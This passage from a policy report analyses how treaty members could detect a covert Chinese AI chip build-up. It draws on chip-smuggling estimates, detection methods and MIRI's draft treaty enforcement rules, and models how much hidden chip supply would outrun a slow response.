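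### What members would look for

The table gives the smallest cluster size at which Scher and colleagues consider each detection method very useful to foreign governments. The last column describes how the method would work if the chips came from a hidden factory that used only Chinese tools.

| Method | Smallest cluster | Against all-domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 H100e | Works as well as before |
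| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 H100e | Works as well as before |
| Inspections | 100 H100e | Useful once other evidence points to a site |
| Sales and supply records | 16 H100e | Little use, because no foreign company has the records |
| Whistleblowers | 16 H100e | Possibly better, because a factory needs more people |

One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Such a data centre needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. These signs get weaker as clusters get smaller, and for clusters below 10,000 H100e, treaty members would rely mostly on records and people.

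Scher and colleagues expect supply tracking to expose even secret government programmes, because those programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. A government that made its own chips with its own tools would not have bought them through those channels.

The build-up would need many more people than developing a leading AI model. The foundry SMIC had about 20,000 employees in 2023, while the developers of leading models usually credit a few hundred contributors. The draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Nobody knows how many Chinese engineers would take up the offer.

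### What the 2025 study of verification found

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify a treaty without the others. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two more use devices attached to the chips, one to read the data passing between them and the other to measure things such as power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

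Methods that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Methods that monitor chips could eventually leave much less room for error, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The study, which draws on 18 expert interviews, does not estimate when that progress might come or how likely a violator is to be caught.

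Better chip monitoring would do little against an undeclared stock, because inspectors can't attach devices to chips they haven't found. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty's chance of catching a cheater is roughly its chance of catching one at its weakest point, since a rational cheater would cheat there. Members could therefore monitor every declared data centre perfectly and be no more likely to find a hidden one. Their study also concerns clusters of thousands of chips running for months, so a project with 1,000 H100e might be too small for its methods.

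### What chip smuggling shows about hidden flows

American export controls have tested how well outsiders can measure a hidden flow of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the same flow in two ways. The first started outside China, with indictments and news reports of chips that had gone missing from legitimate sales. Those allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90 percent of it from two cases. Epoch AI lowered the figure because some allegations might be wrong and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators had found a quarter of the total, partly because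 about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud are detected.

The other estimate was based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added a share for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the missing chips. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips.

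The top of Epoch AI's range is 5.5 times the bottom, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes they catch between 10 and 80 percent. A secret supply of chips could go unnoticed within a range that wide. If an all-domestic industry made 150,000 H100e in its first year, as in the central case, and grew 30 percent a year, its total output would equal the gap between the top and bottom of the range after about four and a half years. A project receiving a tenth of that output would take 12 years to accumulate the same amount.

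Other estimates are no tighter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range from 194,000 to 1.35 million, and says a tight range is unknowable. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers. The estimates also aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from a report by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the same report.

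Treaty members might still notice a project without being able to measure it. By 2024, reporters had found dozens of dealers offering banned chips, so people knew about the smuggling long before anyone could say how large it was. Treaty members would probably have the same problem, because evidence that China had some undeclared chips would not show whether it had 20,000 or 500,000. Governments would want to know that before risking a confrontation.

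Smuggling is an imperfect guide because a secret state project could be harder or easier to detect. Smugglers need customers and foreign suppliers, and American prosecutors can charge people who live in the United States. A state project would have no dealers for reporters to call. But the smugglers faced weak enforcement. CNAS found that the American budget for enforcing export controls had fallen in real terms, and that smugglers had probably made more than twice that budget in profit from three reported cases. Intelligence agencies looking for a superintelligence project would spend far more.

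### How likely a hidden project is to be found

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort because it would need so many researchers and so much equipment, including AI chips. They are less sure it would notice small projects, and they name covert projects by member states as one of the main ways the treaty could fail.

The AI Futures Project thinks governments would very probably detect a covert project with 500,000 H100e. It is more confident about detection in 2040, because it expects better lie detectors by then and ways to check AI workloads without exposing secrets. Its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan, and they remain very uncertain.

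Other optimistic judgements do not apply to a project with its own chip factory. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects, and MIRI expects untracked chips in countries outside the treaty to break down and become obsolete.

None of these people estimates the yearly chance of detection, which is needed for a comparison with accumulation times. If outsiders had a 25 percent chance of noticing the project each year, it would have about a 24 percent chance of going unnoticed for five years. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing it within three years, they would need a 54 percent chance each year. The judgements above make that yearly chance plausible for hundreds of thousands of H100e, but nothing in the evidence supports it for a few thousand.

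### From suspicion to action

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines once somebody raises a concern. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, inspectors must get access to the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

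The Council could order an inspection only if all its members agreed, so China could block an inspection of its own territory. China could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but it would leave the other members without proof.

The draft therefore also lets members act without the Council. A member with credible evidence that another country is trying to build a superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. It must first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. It must also publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

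The first evidence would probably be ambiguous. In that situation, Baker and colleagues suggest smaller steps, such as asking for an explanation, investigating one site, demanding more intrusive monitoring, asking for a temporary shutdown of some clusters or imposing partial penalties. These steps would lower the risk of attacking an innocent country, but each would delay the response.

The hardest question is how other countries would respond to a Chinese build-up. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Strikes on Chinese factories could start a nuclear war, so other countries would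 more likely impose sanctions, sabotage the project or restart their own AI development. Sanctions work slowly and may not work at all. MIRI's figures of hours and days are therefore a poor guide to how long the whole response would take, and a total of several years is plausible.

### The output at which the treaty loses

The stock formula can be turned round to find how much first-year supply a hidden project would need to win the race. If members want to prevent a stock of X and take R years to respond, the project wins when its supply is greater than:

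P* = X(g + d) / (e^(gR) − e^(−dR))

The table assumes that supply grows 30 percent a year and that wear is 10 percent (d = 0.1). Response time starts with the project's first chip.

| Stock to prevent | One-year response | Three-year response | Five-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 920 | 250 | 120 |
| 100,000 H100e | 92,000 | 25,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 million H100e | 920,000 | 250,000 | 120,000 |
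| 10 million H100e | 9.2 million | 2.5 million | 1.2 million |

With 30 percent wear, the project would need between 10 and 38 percent more.

First-year output in the central case is 150,000 H100e. If a project took all of it, even a one-year response would be too slow to prevent a stock of 100,000 H100e. A three-year response would prevent a stock of a million, but a five-year response would not. If the project got only a tenth of the output, a three-year response would prevent a stock of 100,000, but a five-year response would be too slow.

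In the high case, a project that took all of the output would have a million H100e before any response in the table was complete. In the low case, it would still have fewer than 100,000 after five years. A limit of 1,000 H100e fails in all three cases, even if the project gets only a tenth of the output.

In the central case, each lithography machine accounts for 16,000 H100e a year. At that rate, a treaty with a three-year response could prevent a stock of one million H100e even if about 15 machines went undetected. The limit would be 57 machines with a one-year response and only seven with a five-year response. Preventing a stock of 100,000 H100e with a three-year response would allow for only one undetected machine.

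Larger projects would probably be noticed sooner, but they would also add more chips before the treaty's members could act. Suppose spies always noticed a project when its stock reached 10,000 H100e, and members then needed three years to confirm, agree and act. A project that took all the central output would pass 10,000 in 24 days and have about 620,000 when members acted. A project that took a tenth of the output would pass 10,000 after nearly eight months and have about 79,000 when members acted. In both cases, most of the chips would arrive during those three years.

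Members could gain more time by noticing the factory before it made any chips. An advanced chip factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip. If members noticed a hidden one two years before its first chip, a three-year response would end one year after production began. To reach a million H100e by then, the project would have to make 920,000 in its first year instead of 250,000. Noticing a factory this early is also the only realistic way to enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit, because a few thousand H100e could break it in days.

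Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need a decade or more, which would leave time for even a five-year response. However, this estimate assumes a fixed stock of hidden chips.

### Limits that tighten as domestic tools spread

A treaty that kept the same rules would get weaker as China built more machines. If the treaty could still work with 15 machines unaccounted for, inspectors could lose track of one in nine of the machines China would have built by 2032 on the middle path, but only one in 40 of those built by 2040. Newer machines would probably also make more chips each, so inspectors could miss fewer than 15.

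Lower limits on training runs or cluster size would not solve this problem. Scher and colleagues consider reducing the registration threshold from 16 H100e to 8, but a project that ignored the current threshold would ignore the lower one too. Limits on toolmaking would help more because they would slow the supply of chips. If they stopped hidden output from growing, a project would need 250,000 H100e a year to reach a million within five years, about twice the first-year supply it would need with 30 percent growth.

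MIRI's draft treaty allows a cap on chip production, controls transfers of chipmaking equipment, and restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. If it took effect before Chinese machines could make 7-nanometre chips, it could prohibit the work needed to reach that point. Members might then catch a violation while engineers were still improving the machines, years before those machines produced an accelerator. Enforcing the research restriction would mean persuading China to give up its effort to become independent of foreign suppliers.

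The draft also lets the head of its technical body immediately lower the training limits, shrink the permitted cluster size or widen the research restrictions if waiting would be dangerous. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them, and either the United States or China could block approval. China would be asked to approve tighter rules just as its own chipmaking tools became good enough to make them necessary.

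Negotiators could avoid that vote by writing the steps into the treaty from the start. For example, the number of inspections could rise automatically with every 50 immersion machines China built. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could hold a fixed limit on computing power forever, since chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. They see rules on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more time for building defences.

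Automatic steps would also depend on an honest count of Chinese machines. Sales records for the machines' Japanese parts are now the best check on that count, but they will become less useful as Chinese-made parts replace the Japanese ones.
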